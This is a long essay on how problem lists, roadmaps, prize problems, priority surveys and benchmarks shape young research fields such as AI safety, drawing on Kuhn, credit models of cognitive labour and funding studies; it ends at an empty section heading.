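# When problem lists and roadmaps help or hinder a young research field

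## What problem lists and roadmaps are, and what makes a field young

A problem list is a published set of open questions that its authors want a field to work on. The most famous is David Hilbert's set of 23 mathematical problems from 1900. Researchers in conservation biology, electronics, astrobiology and many other subjects have since written their own lists, hoping that colleagues, students and funders would take up the questions. Some lists brought people together, while others attracted few researchers, went out of date, or kept a field busy with questions that turned out to matter little.

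AI safety research seeks to prevent or reduce the harms that AI systems cause, although *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that this simple account clashes with how people in the field talk about it. CeSIA's textbook chapter *AI Safety is Challenging* acknowledges that people in the field disagree about the core problems and the main threats. They produce so many lists because of these disagreements, but newcomers and funders have to choose a direction before the disagreements end.

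### Five kinds of list

A plain problem list usually has no dates or funding attached, and its authority comes from its author's reputation. Precision varies widely between lists, and sometimes between entries in the same list. *Open Problems*, an early post on the forum LessWrong, called for such a list on "Friendly AI", an older name for AI that is good for humanity. The post asked for each entry to define its problem with some precision, explain how it relates to the others, point to existing work and suggest directions for more.

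A roadmap is a list of what researchers must achieve, in what order, and by when. The practice comes from industrial planning, where the semiconductor makers' roadmap is the standard example. Garcia and Bray (1997), in *Fundamentals of Technology Roadmapping*, described the method for Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory. Planners begin with what a product has to do, turn that need into performance targets, and then lay out the alternative technologies and the milestones for reaching the targets. For example, if the need is a car that uses less fuel, planners should start from that need and consider lightweight composite materials as one possible way to meet it, rather than start from the composites. Garcia and Bray allow for several paths at once when uncertainty is high.

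Galvin (1998), in *Science Roadmaps*, urged scientists to adopt roadmaps, but used the term more loosely, to mean an extended look at a field's future that draws on the knowledge and imagination of its leading people. In July of that year, NASA's *Astrobiology Roadmap Workshop* (1998) applied the method to a field that the agency called nascent. Participants were to plan the study of life in the universe for 2000 to 2020, with most attention to the first ten years, and to work out which missions and technologies their goals required. They had no product to start from, so they first had to agree on the field's fundamental questions, which an engineer with a fuel target doesn't need to do.

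A prize problem offers a cash reward for a solution. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered $1 million for each of seven classic problems, the Millennium Prize Problems, with no time limit. Under its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018), only the institute may award a prize or interpret the rules. According to its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, it will consider a solution only after publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. A problem can therefore be solved years before the institute recognizes the solution. A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, appeared on 20 November 2026, and MathWorld's encyclopedia entry *Millennium Prize Problems* lists the problem as solved mathematically but "active" at the institute.

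In a community priority survey, many people propose questions and then vote on them. Sutherland, Adams and colleagues (2009), in *One hundred questions of importance to the conservation of global biological diversity*, gathered 2,291 questions from 761 people, shortened the list by an email vote and chose the final hundred at a two-day workshop. They hoped to point researchers in new directions and help funders decide what to fund, but they had no power to make either group follow the list.

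The last form, the benchmark, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare methods or AI systems. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, add a social condition: a community has to adopt the tasks as its shared framework for comparison. They trace the practice to speech recognition and machine translation in the 1980s, where researchers worked from public training data and a referee scored every entry. People who had once updated their results twice a year could now test an idea every hour. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, later played the same role in computer vision. A benchmark amounts to a problem list with a single entry and a built-in success criterion, the test that decides whether a problem counts as solved. The score is exact, but it is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in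 for a goal that is hard to measure directly. The goal behind ImageNet, for example, was visual understanding in general.

| Form | Example | Precision | Dates | Money | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem list | Hilbert's problems | Varies by entry | None | None | The author's reputation |
| Roadmap | NASA's plan for astrobiology | Goals, with the missions and technology they need | 2000 to 2020 | The sponsor's programmes | The sponsor |
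| Prize problem | Millennium Prize Problems | One official description for each problem | No deadline | $1 million each | The Clay institute alone |
| Priority survey | The hundred conservation questions | Broad questions | None | None of its own | Advisory only |
| Benchmark | ImageNet | An exact score on fixed data | None | None required | Researchers who accept the score |

Many documents mix these forms. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed more than 20 leaders and experts on protecting AI systems from theft and attack, held a workshop to rank the answers, and then had specialists write up projects for each priority. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems ranked first for importance, while an open library of trusted security tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness.

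### What a young field lacks

A young field is one without settled methods, shared standards of evidence or agreed examples of good results. The usual account of this condition is in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn used "paradigm" to mean an achievement impressive enough to draw people away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. Before Newton, people who studied light shared no paradigm. Each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, chose freely which observations to explain, and addressed much of his book to members of other schools.

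Kuhn's more detailed case is electricity in the early eighteenth century. One group of experimenters treated attraction and the generation of electricity by rubbing as the basic phenomena, and put off work on conduction for as long as they could. Another considered repulsion as basic as attraction. A third thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors. Without a common theory, all facts seemed equally relevant, so people collected whatever was easy to find and often missed what later proved important. For example, hardly any early writers mentioned that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, because the effect looked mechanical and they had no reason to record it.

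Because they believed electricity was a fluid, several members of the fluid school tried to bottle it, and in the early 1740s this led to the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar did the most to persuade the rest of the field. Electricians could then agree on which experiments were worth doing, and they stopped arguing over fundamentals.

Kuhn called the work that follows such an agreement puzzle-solving. A puzzle, in his sense, must have an assured solution and rules that limit both the acceptable answers and the steps towards them. A jigsaw made up of random pieces from two different boxes fails the first requirement. He thought that a cure for cancer or the design of a lasting peace might fail it too, however much they matter, because they may have no solution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*,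 an exemplary result suggests new puzzles, suggests ways of attacking them, and sets the standard for judging the answers.

A bare list of questions performs only the first of these functions. Hilbert could leave the other two to his readers because mathematicians already agreed on what a proof was. A young field lacks that kind of agreement, so anyone writing a list for it must either supply methods and standards along with the questions or hope that they emerge from the work.

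Kuhn's account is a limited guide because it rests on historical cases, mostly from physics and chemistry. He also treated medicine, technology and law as exceptions to part of it, because an external social need gives those fields their purpose. AI safety also serves an external social need, so its researchers, unlike the students of light in Kuhn's example, may share a purpose long before they share a method.

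### Why a list can do more good, and more harm, in a young field

Students in a mature science learn the open questions from textbooks and supervisors, but newcomers to a young field have no such textbook, or have several that disagree. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. They warn that without comparative guidance, new entrants and funders may simply follow the most visible laboratories or the prevailing approach, crowding out less publicised work of greater value. A lack of common standards can also drive people away. Pugh (2001) complained that software design researchers had no agreed way to evaluate one another's work, which made it harder to publish and get funding and pushed people towards other topics. He asked for benchmarks and challenge problems as a partial remedy,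 because demanding rigorous experiments from everyone would have shrunk the field.

The same uncertainty also makes lists dangerous. When nobody yet knows which questions are right, a list may fix attention on the wrong ones, and the newcomers who need it most are the least able to notice. If the electricians who cared mainly about attraction had published a list of open problems in the 1730s, they would probably have put conduction, the effect that led to the Leyden jar, near the bottom. A reader of *Open Problems* raised the same worry about AI, saying that each approach to building a Friendly AI has its own open problems and asking whether the proposed list assumed a particular approach. The author promised to mark which problems belonged to which scenario, and admitted that nobody knew which scenario would come about.

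Surveying many people reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly researchers whose papers they had cited as examples in their own classification, and respondents rated only areas they knew. A direction that nobody had published on could hardly do well.

Still, committing early to a partial view isn't necessarily a mistake. The fluid theorists could barely explain the known facts about attraction and repulsion, yet they made the key discovery. Kuhn quotes Francis Bacon's remark that truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion. The study of electricity would have been hurt if everyone had followed a single school's problem list.

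### What would count as help

A list helps a field if the people it influences produce more valuable results, sooner, than they would have without it. It hinders the field if their results are less valuable or come later. The comparison includes people who enter from other fields, so the work they gave up counts against the list.

By this standard, solved entries prove little. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, 141 years before the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a prize for it, and mathematicians would have kept working on it without the prize. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, another of the seven problems, in 2002 and 2003 and later refused the prize, so the money is unlikely to have motivated him. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) lists the aims of the prizes as showing the public that mathematics has an open frontier,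 stressing the value of working on the deepest problems, and recognising great achievements. It does not list faster solutions as an aim. A list can therefore achieve its aims without changing the pace of research.

Inspiring stories about problem lists also need to be compared with what would probably have happened without the list. *Open Problems* begins with Albert Einstein, who read a book by Henri Poincaré that named three unsolved problems in physics and dealt with all of them in 1905. One was Brownian motion, the random jiggling of particles in water. Marian Smoluchowski independently developed a theory of it and published in 1906, so even if Poincaré's book did set Einstein to work, it may have brought the solution to that problem forward by about a year.

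Shifts in attention are easier to measure than gains in value, and easy to mistake for them. If ten researchers move from one worthwhile problem to another of equal worth, the second topic gets more papers but the field gains nothing. The field loses if too many researchers crowd onto one problem and neglect others of similar worth. Timing can also mislead. In *Better Science Through Benchmarking*, Sim writes that rapid technical progress often accompanies the spread of a benchmark because benchmarks are closely tied to their field's paradigm. If so, some of the progress that people credit to benchmarks may come from the growing agreement that made the benchmarks possible.

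The hardest part of the test is deciding which results are "valuable", because members of a young field disagree about this. Later researchers can judge better, although the list may have shaped their taste too.

### Four conditions to test

Four conditions might separate the lists that help from those that hinder. They are hypotheses, and any of them could fail.

One condition is that the problems are well-posed, meaning that competent people would agree whether a proposed answer solves them. This is close to Kuhn's demand for rules, and it should let researchers build on a result instead of arguing over whether it is one. But being well-posed cannot be sufficient. Raji and colleagues cite Kiri Wagstaff's complaint that many machine-learning researchers competed to classify irises and mushrooms on standard datasets, with no visible effect on botany or mycology. It may not be necessary either,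 and a vague list that led to good work would be evidence that it isn't.

A list may also need a stable target, meaning a goal that stays the same and remains worth reaching while people work towards it. Chip makers had one for decades, which was to keep shrinking the transistor. When the object of study changes quickly, a question can stop mattering before anyone answers it, unless it is small enough to answer in time.

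Buy-in is the willingness of the people who do and fund the research to act on the list. Garcia and Bray put leadership and sponsorship before any drafting. But researchers may most readily embrace a list of work they already planned to do, and such a list would have little effect despite strong buy-in.

The remaining condition is a revision mechanism, a standing procedure for adding, correcting and retiring entries. Review and updating are the last step in Garcia and Bray's process, and Rob Kirby's lists of problems in topology are a well-known mathematical example of lists that are revised. Revision makes a list less stable, and researchers will hesitate to spend five years on an entry that may be removed within a year. But if nobody corrects the list, newcomers will keep finding questions on it that others have already answered or abandoned.

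## How a shared list coordinates researchers

John Wentworth argued in the LessWrong post *Open Problems Create Paradigms* that a well-written open problem can give a young field the starting points and standards it lacks, as well as prestige. Prestige can draw researchers to a neglected problem, but it can also draw too many of them to the same problem.

### What a listed problem does

In Wentworth's model, an open problem defines the task, explains the context, gives people who want to work on it a place to start, and creates a status reward for whoever solves it.

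Defining a problem means making it well-posed, so that researchers can agree on what counts as a solution. Wentworth's test is to imagine showing a proposed solution to 50 researchers and asking each whether it solves the problem. He expected them to disagree about solutions to embedded agency, the problem of describing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, although a series of essays had brought the field closer to agreement.

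A problem's context covers why a solution would be valuable, why it is hard to find and what people have already tried. It also helps to justify the definition, because there is a reason to keep the wording if solving a differently worded problem wouldn't clearly bring the same benefit. Explaining why existing techniques fall short gives newcomers a foothold, because they can begin where those techniques fail.

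The status reward depends on common knowledge, meaning that people know the problem is important and hard, and know that others know it too. A student who is convinced that a question matters can't expect a hiring committee to agree unless a respected figure has already told the whole field that it does.

Quanta Magazine's *A New Agenda for Low-Dimensional Topology* describes an example from the career of the topologist Rob Kirby. In 1963, as a graduate student, Kirby went to a conference in Seattle where John Milnor presented a list of the seven most important open problems in topology, the study of deformable shapes. The last was the annulus conjecture, which says the space between two suitably defined spheres always has the shape of an annulus, like the region between two concentric circles. In 1969 Kirby proved it for five dimensions and above, with some restrictions on the spheres. The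 University of California, Los Angeles promoted him straight from assistant to full professor and doubled his salary, and two years later he won the Veblen Prize in geometry.

Kirby partly credits Milnor's list for his success, because it gave him a wider choice of projects than the people around him in graduate school could. But his account is that of someone who succeeded, and it doesn't show how many students picked one of the seven problems and made no progress, or whether he would have found the conjecture without Milnor.

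Kirby's lists now affect other people's careers. John Baldwin, a mathematician at Boston College, told Quanta Magazine that when a candidate has solved a Kirby problem, recommenders mention it in their letters. Arunima Ray's doctoral adviser gave her a copy of the list soon after she passed her qualifying exams in 2011, to show her which big problems interested people. Students therefore work from the same list as the people who will later judge them.

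Wentworth warned that problems that are easy to explain can reach more people, and so win more status, than more valuable problems that are harder to explain. As a remedy, he suggested a framework for choosing important problems and recognising their solutions. People could understand the framework without understanding the problems. Kirby's lists come close to this, because a dean who can't follow a proof about four-dimensional shapes can still understand that a candidate solved a Kirby problem. But the dean is then relying on the editors' taste, which changes over time. Maggie Miller, an editor of the latest list, says that mathematicians consider some subfields prestigious and don't care about others.

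Wentworth also predicted that someone with good writing skills, a wide reach and a good set of problems could create a field from nothing. The success of Milnor's and Kirby's lists can't confirm this, because those lists served an established branch of mathematics.

### Why credit can spread researchers out

If prestige only attracted researchers, they would all work on the most prestigious problem. Philosophers of science have studied what might prevent this. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined a community of chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or guess at the structure and build models. They all agree that an individual chemist has a better chance with the photographs, so they all use them. In Kitcher's example, only model-building would have worked, so the chemists have not found the structure.

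Each chemist made a sensible choice, but the community should have divided its effort among the competing approaches. Kitcher argued that geology had benefited from such a division. In the 1920s and 1930s, physical arguments seemed to rule out Alfred Wegener's theory that continents move, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing it.

To work out when a community should divide between methods, Kitcher modelled each method's chance of success as a function of the number of people, n, who use it. In the simplest version this is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the limit the chance approaches as n grows and k measures how quickly it rises. Each additional person adds less than the one before. Suppose N people are available and X-rays have the better prospects, so p₁ is larger than p₂. The community should still divide if ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. A split is therefore more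 likely to be best when the community is large, when extra people quickly improve a method's chance of success, or when the methods' prospects are close.

Kitcher then imagined a neighbouring country whose chemists care only about winning a prize. If everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win, a chemist's chance of the prize is the chance that the method works, divided by the number of people using it. Once enough chemists are using X-rays, model-building offers better odds and some of them switch. Under some conditions, these selfish chemists come close to the best possible split between the two methods with nobody directing them.

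Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used this kind of reasoning to explain why scientists give the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He argued that this rule is especially efficient where a second success adds little, as when someone has already found a molecule's structure. Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, describes how a scientist who wants this credit is drawn both to projects that are likely to succeed and to projects with few rivals.

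Self-interest can also fail to spread researchers across methods. Some methods achieve very little until enough people use them, so a chemist who leaves a crowded method for one of these gains nothing by moving alone, and in a large community everyone may stay put. Kitcher suggested that the head of a laboratory could solve this by moving a whole group at once. A published list might do the same without anyone in charge, because if it leads a dozen people to expect one another to take up a neglected problem, each of them has a reason to move.

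### Ten researchers and two problems

A small example shows how much a list can change through credit alone. Ten researchers each choose either problem A, which is worth 10 to society, or problem B, which is worth 8. Each has an independent 20% chance of solving their problem. A second solution adds nothing, and researchers who solve the same problem split the credit equally.

If n people work on a problem and each independently has a 20% chance of solving it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^n. Each person's expected credit is the problem's worth times this chance, divided by n. This holds even if the first solver takes all the credit, as long as everyone is equally likely to be first.

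| People on A | People on B | Expected value to society | Expected credit per person on A | Expected credit per person on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 12.1 | 1.34 | 1.08 |
| 6 | 4 | 12.1 | 1.23 | 1.18 |
| 7 | 3 | 11.8 | 1.13 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 0 | 8.9 | 0.89 | None |

If the researchers ignore one another, each prefers A, because someone working alone can expect 2 from A and only 1.6 from B. All ten choose A, and the expected value to society is 8.9.

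If the researchers can see one another's choices, they settle at six on A and four on B. Someone who left A would be one of five on B and expect 1.08 instead of 1.23. Someone who left B would be one of seven on A and expect 1.13 instead of 1.18. The total expected value is now 12.1, the highest possible, which a split of five and five also reaches.

Suppose someone then publishes a list with A at the top, which triples the prestige of solving A without changing its value to society. The researchers now have 30 units of credit to share for A. Even with all ten working on A, each can expect 2.68 units, while anyone who moved to B alone could expect only 1.6. All ten choose A, and the expected value falls back to 8.9. Raising A's prestige to anything above about 1.8 times its original level would have had the same effect.

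If the list had tripled the prestige of both problems, the six-four split would not have changed, because the researchers compare the two problems. A list could also have helped. If nobody had heard of B, all ten researchers would already have been working on A, and a list that gave both problems their proper weight would have raised the expected value from 8.9 to 12.1.

Too many researchers can choose the same problem even when its prestige matches its value. If A really were worth 30, all ten would still choose it, for an expected value of 26.8, but eight on A and two on B would yield 27.8. This happens because shared credit gives each person an equal share of the group's expected value, while society gains only what one more person adds. The tenth person on A adds 0.8, about half of what the same person would add by starting on B.

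### What the credit models leave out

The six-four split depends on everyone knowing how many people are working on each problem. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, doubted that scientists know this outside very small fields, and used simulations to test how much it matters. They placed 500 simulated scientists on a surface where distance represented difficulty of communication, and each scientist could see only the colleagues within a set radius. The scientists chose between two projects, one of which needed more people to reach the same chance of success. With full information, a majority worked on the harder project, which was best for the community. When the radius fell from 24 units to 12, the majority moved to the easier project, and below 7 units nobody worked on the harder one. Scientists who saw few rivals overestimated how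 much they could add to the easier project.

Some simulated scientists also chose the wrong project when they could see what everyone else was working on but disagreed about how easy the projects were. Of the 500 scientists, between 1% and 12% wrongly chose the easier project, as before, depending on how widely their opinions varied and how different the projects were. With only 50 scientists, about 17% wrongly chose the harder project instead. Muldoon and Weisberg concluded that the priority rule makes the crowding worse in large communities, contrary to what Strevens had argued.

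A young field is often small enough for people to know what their colleagues are doing, which counts in favour of Kitcher's model. But its members have little experience to judge each project's chances by, so they are likely to disagree about them. A list can help people keep track of their colleagues' work if it records who is working on each entry. If it includes only which problems are important, it gives everyone the same reason to choose the same problem, without showing them that others have chosen it too.

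A further objection is that most research isn't a race. According to Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, the credit models suit cases with a definite finish, such as the search for the structure of DNA. More often, groups build on one another's work. For example, one group made artificial versions of the units of DNA, another built them into a strand, and a third calculated the electronic properties and stability of the molecules. None of these successes ended work on the topic. A list of well-posed problems turns part of a field into races, so the credit models may describe listed problems better than they describe research as a whole. In a young field, though, few problems may be posed well enough to list.

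Weisberg and Muldoon simulated scientists exploring a landscape of possible approaches. Mavericks, who avoided approaches that others had already tried, did far better than followers, who sought them out. This suggests that a shared list could do harm if it turns mavericks into followers, but the evidence is weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* calls the criticisms of this result convincing, but adds that modified versions of the simulation do show a benefit from diversity.

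The credit models also assume that a reported solution is correct. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, argues that this is often false, and that the priority rule makes the problem worse by giving little or no credit to people who repeat experiments to check them. In an experimental field, a listed problem could therefore be wrongly marked as solved for years because researchers have little to gain from testing the answer. Credit also depends on how news of a discovery spreads. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, argue that this undermines the idea that the priority rule simply rewards people for the benefits they produce.

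### How far a listed question should reach

All these credit models start with a fixed set of projects, but a list's author has to choose the projects and decide how far beyond current knowledge to reach. *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2024) models this choice mathematically. It places all possible questions along a line, with similar questions close together. The answer to each question is the height of a curve above its point on the line. The curve is a Brownian path, which wanders up and down at random along the line.

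Answering a question reveals one point on the curve. People can then guess the answers to nearby questions, but their guesses get worse with distance. Carnehl and Schneider mention a real case, in which knowledge of other proteins helped Moderna develop its COVID-19 vaccine in a single weekend.

The model measures uncertainty as variance. Beyond the last known answer, the variance equals the distance d from that answer. Between two known answers that are X apart, it is only d(X − d)/X, because the curve has to pass through both. If the variance is below a threshold q, society acts on its best guess and gains 1 − variance/q. Otherwise it leaves the question alone and gains nothing. The value of knowledge is the sum of these gains over all questions.

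If a researcher answers a question at distance d beyond the frontier, the value of knowledge rises by d − d²/6q, for distances up to 4q. The first term measures how many questions now lie between two known answers, and the second subtracts for how vague people's guesses about them are. Answering a question very close to the frontier adds little because people could already guess the answer, while answering a very distant one leaves a wide gap where guesses are poor. The value rises most at a distance of 3q, by 1.5q. It rises by only 0.83q at a distance of q, and by about 1.15q at 6q.

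Left to themselves, researchers choose a distance between 2q and 3q, short of 3q because more uncertain questions take more effort to answer. They also fail more often than society would like. They search around their best guess, so they miss the answer if it lies far from that guess. In the basic model, later researchers know only about successes, so they repeat the same failed search. Carnehl and Schneider think that researchers who knew about the failure would turn to a different question, so a list that recorded failed attempts could save a field some wasted effort.

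A patient funder can sometimes do better by aiming beyond 3q, which Carnehl and Schneider call a moonshot. An answer at a distance of 6q adds 1.15q at first, less than the 1.5q from a question at the best distance, but it also creates a gap for the next researcher to fill. The variance in the middle of the gap is 1.5q, half the variance at 3q beyond the frontier. The next researcher can therefore have the same chance of success with half the resources, and success adds about 1.85q, bringing the total to 3q. Two researchers who each stopped short of 3q would have added less and run a greater risk of failing.

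The moonshot is worthwhile only if research costs are intermediate. If research is very expensive, the next researcher will probably fail anyway. If research costs nothing, researchers already go out to 3q at each step, and two such steps also add 3q, with more of the gain coming early. *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge* (Gans, 2026) confirms that without costs the best plan never includes a moonshot. Distance matters too, because an answer that is too far away gives later researchers little guidance. Carnehl and Schneider's main result also assumes that the funder can secure the first discovery at no cost, but their numerical checks gave the same result when they included its cost.

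Someone who writes a problem list can give prestige to a distant problem and list the questions that would connect it to what people already know, though they can't guarantee a discovery. Those connecting questions deserve prestige too. Carnehl and Schneider found that when research is going well and chances to intervene are rare, a funder should finish filling the gap between an old moonshot and existing knowledge before starting a new one. The prestige for connecting questions should still be limited, because Gans found that when a citation system gives too much credit for shared contributions, researchers spend too much effort filling gaps.

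The model assumes that everyone can see which questions lie close together. Members of a young field may disagree about that, as early researchers of electricity disagreed about which effects were basic. One group may regard a problem as a moonshot, while a second sees it as a routine step and a third as a dead end.

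## Measured effects of lists and targeted funding on what gets studied

Models of credit and discovery suggest how a list could redirect researchers, but only data can show whether lists do so. The main difficulty is knowing what researchers would have studied without the list. Lists tend to include questions that look important and ready for an answer, which other researchers are often about to take up anyway. A topic can therefore grow quickly after it appears on a list even if nobody reads the list.

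### What became of the hundred conservation questions

According to the British Ecological Society's *100 Questions to Conserve Global Biodiversity*, the conservation list was a response to the gap between what academics study and what conservationists need them to study. Sutherland and colleagues brought together 12 academics and representatives of 21 international organisations to compile an initial 2,291 questions. After an email vote, 44 people met in Cambridge and chose the final hundred. One is whether ecosystems stop working properly once biodiversity loss passes some critical threshold.

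Almost ten years later, Jucker, Wintle and colleagues scored each question for relevance and effort in *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*. To measure relevance, they asked 222 conservation scientists and practitioners to each rate ten randomly chosen questions, on a scale of 1 to 10, by how much an answer would help biodiversity worldwide. Each question received about 22 ratings, and those from people who knew the topic well counted for more.

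The researchers measured effort by counting review articles published since the start of 2009. Their searches returned 23,611 reviews. When a question had more than 100, they checked a random 100. They judged 2,142 of the 6,934 reviews they checked to be pertinent, which scaled up to an average of 53 pertinent reviews per question. Reviews are a rough proxy for research, but the number of reviews on a question had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of ordinary papers.

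The correlation between relevance and effort was much weaker, at 0.29. Jucker and colleagues defined a knowledge gap as a question in the upper half for relevance and the lower half for effort, and found 21. There would have been about 25 if relevance and effort were unrelated, so research effort matched the respondents' priorities only slightly better than chance.

Many of the neglected questions were about rivers, lakes and other freshwater ecosystems. Over five years, researchers had published 72% more papers on conserving marine biodiversity than freshwater biodiversity. Other neglected questions were about society, such as how education and economic growth shape people's relationship with nature, or how to build lasting public support for conservation. Three of the five questions with the lowest effort scores were about the effects of conservation projects. By contrast, four of the ten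 most relevant questions and four of the ten most studied were about climate change.

Citations give a more direct sign of the list's influence. By July 2016, 229 papers had cited it, but 104 of them only to support a general statement that conserving biodiversity matters. Another 32 cited it while compiling their own priority lists, and five suggested topics it should have included. Only 70 used it to justify research on a particular question or theme. Some of these researchers had probably chosen a topic first and looked for a supporting citation afterwards. But researchers and funders can also act on a list without citing it.

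These findings don't show what effect the list had, because Jucker and colleagues compared the hundred questions with one another, not with similar questions that had missed the cut, and didn't measure how fast work on each question was growing before 2009. They also measured relevance at the end of the period, and respondents rated topics they knew better as more relevant. Research on a topic may therefore have made it seem more relevant. Jucker and colleagues raised this possibility themselves, asking whether researchers work hardest on the most pressing problems or on topics they know because others have already studied them heavily.

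### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose researchers published 20 papers a year on a question before it was listed and 40 a year afterwards. If papers on a similar unlisted question rose from 20 to 35 a year over the same period, the list accounts for at most five of the 20 extra papers. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that papers on both questions would have increased equally without the list, which is doubtful if experts chose the listed question for a reason, such as knowing that a better instrument was coming. The instrument may then explain the remaining five papers too.

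The choice can also bias the result in the other direction. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied targeted calls at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a large public funder of medical research. Staff told Myers that they used these calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency had no active grants. Scientists may have been avoiding such topics, so a call could attract some scientists and still look like a failure. But Congress also asks NIH for research on particular diseases, and tends to favour those that cause more harm and offer better scientific opportunities, so other calls cover topics that were already attractive to scientists.

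People who compile lists could make a fairer comparison possible. Some of the conservation questions must have narrowly missed the final hundred, and they probably resembled those that narrowly got in. Comparing later work on these two groups would remove much of the bias. Better still, compilers could take a shortlist of 200 good questions, publish a random half, and keep the other half private for a few years.

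### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Myers studied NIH calls that each set money aside for research on a topic the agency had chosen. Scientists who preferred their own topics could apply to NIH's open competitions instead, so Myers could see how far people would move from their earlier work, and for how much money.

He measured the distance by comparing the text of each call with the scientist's earlier publications, using an algorithm from the US National Library of Medicine. The similarity of documents a and b is the sum, over all topics j, of λ(j,a) × λ(j,b) / f(j), where f(j) is how common topic j is in the literature and λ measures how strongly a document's wording points to that topic. All else equal, a shared topic that is 100 times rarer than another adds 100 times as much to the score.

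Similarity to a funding call influenced who applied far more than the size of the budget did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Larger budgets also attracted more applicants.

To estimate how much funding it takes to change what scientists study, Myers modelled each scientist as weighing two things: the expected gain from a call, given its budget and the likely number of rivals, and the burden of applying, which depends on how similar the topic is to their past work. He estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation in topic similarity takes a fourfold increase in funding. The abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in the Marginal Revolution blog post *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million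 a year.

One standard deviation isn't a large move. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A close next project would be to test a dengue vaccine in the same species. A project one standard deviation further away would be to test a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, also in rhesus monkeys.

Moving to a new research topic is difficult partly because a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, and partly because scientists' knowledge and tastes are specialised. Moving may also put later funding at risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined 103,164 NIH grant cycles between 1980 and 2015. The renewal rate was 6.9 percentage points lower for the tenth of grants whose holders had moved furthest from their earlier work than for the tenth whose holders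 had moved least. The data included only successful applications, so some scientists whose grants weren't renewed may never have applied for renewal.

Myers also found that the targeted calls drew more productive scientists, and he concluded that this may more than offset the extra cost. In *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, Mancuso and Broström (2023) point out that the calls led to more publications than open grants did. But the difference seems to come from the kinds of science and scientists involved, not from the targeting itself. A call can therefore look productive because good researchers were already working near its topic.

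The change of direction was also short-lived. According to Mancuso and Broström's summary of Myers's results, winners at first published work that closely matched the call, but the match weakened within a few years. Myers also compared subject headings that appeared in one call with headings that appeared in none, which is close to comparing listed problems with unlisted ones. Dinerstein's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* quotes Myers's conclusion that meaningful long-run change would probably take "much larger, sustained levels of investments".

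These estimates come from laboratory medicine and may not apply to mathematicians or philosophers, who have no equipment to replace. They also measure only the effect of money. A famous problem also offers prestige, and Myers's figures don't show how much that is worth in dollars.

### Losing applicants who moved anyway

Mancuso and Broström's study suggests that a targeted funding call can influence scientists who never receive money from it. They examined 21 such calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research between 2011 and 2018, on subjects such as cybersecurity and materials for energy. The foundation received 1,234 applications and funded 152.

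The study compared each call's text with the titles and abstracts of scientists' papers from five years before the call to five years after. It matched applicants with similar Sweden-based scientists who hadn't applied, using measures such as seniority, publication record and how close their papers had been to the call's text in each of the five years before it.

Losing applicants moved towards the topic by 0.116 standard deviations more than the matched scientists who hadn't applied. Winners moved no further than losers, with an estimated difference of −0.016 standard deviations that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Winners also didn't publish significantly more papers than losers, so extra papers on other topics probably didn't hide a shift towards the topic.

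Mancuso and Broström think that writing a proposal gives researchers new ideas and collaborators, which they keep even if the proposal isn't funded. They conclude that a funder changes research mainly by issuing the call for proposals, not by paying the winners. If so, a problem list might achieve much of the same effect at little cost.

That conclusion is probably too strong. Scientists choose whether to apply, and those who do may already have been moving towards the topic. Matching them on earlier publications reduces this problem but can't account for unpublished work they had already started. Mancuso and Broström accept that some applicants may have proposed research already under way, although they expect this to be less common in targeted calls than in open ones. With only 152 winners, the study could also have missed a modest effect of the funding.

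The applicants also had a chance of winning a grant, which readers of a plain problem list don't. The data covered 156,512 pairings of a call with a scientist who could have applied, and fewer than 1% led to an application. Scientists who saw a call but didn't apply are the most like readers of a list, but the study counted them in the comparison group, so it can't show whether reading about a topic, without writing a proposal, changes anyone's research.

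### What happened to patients' and clinicians' priorities

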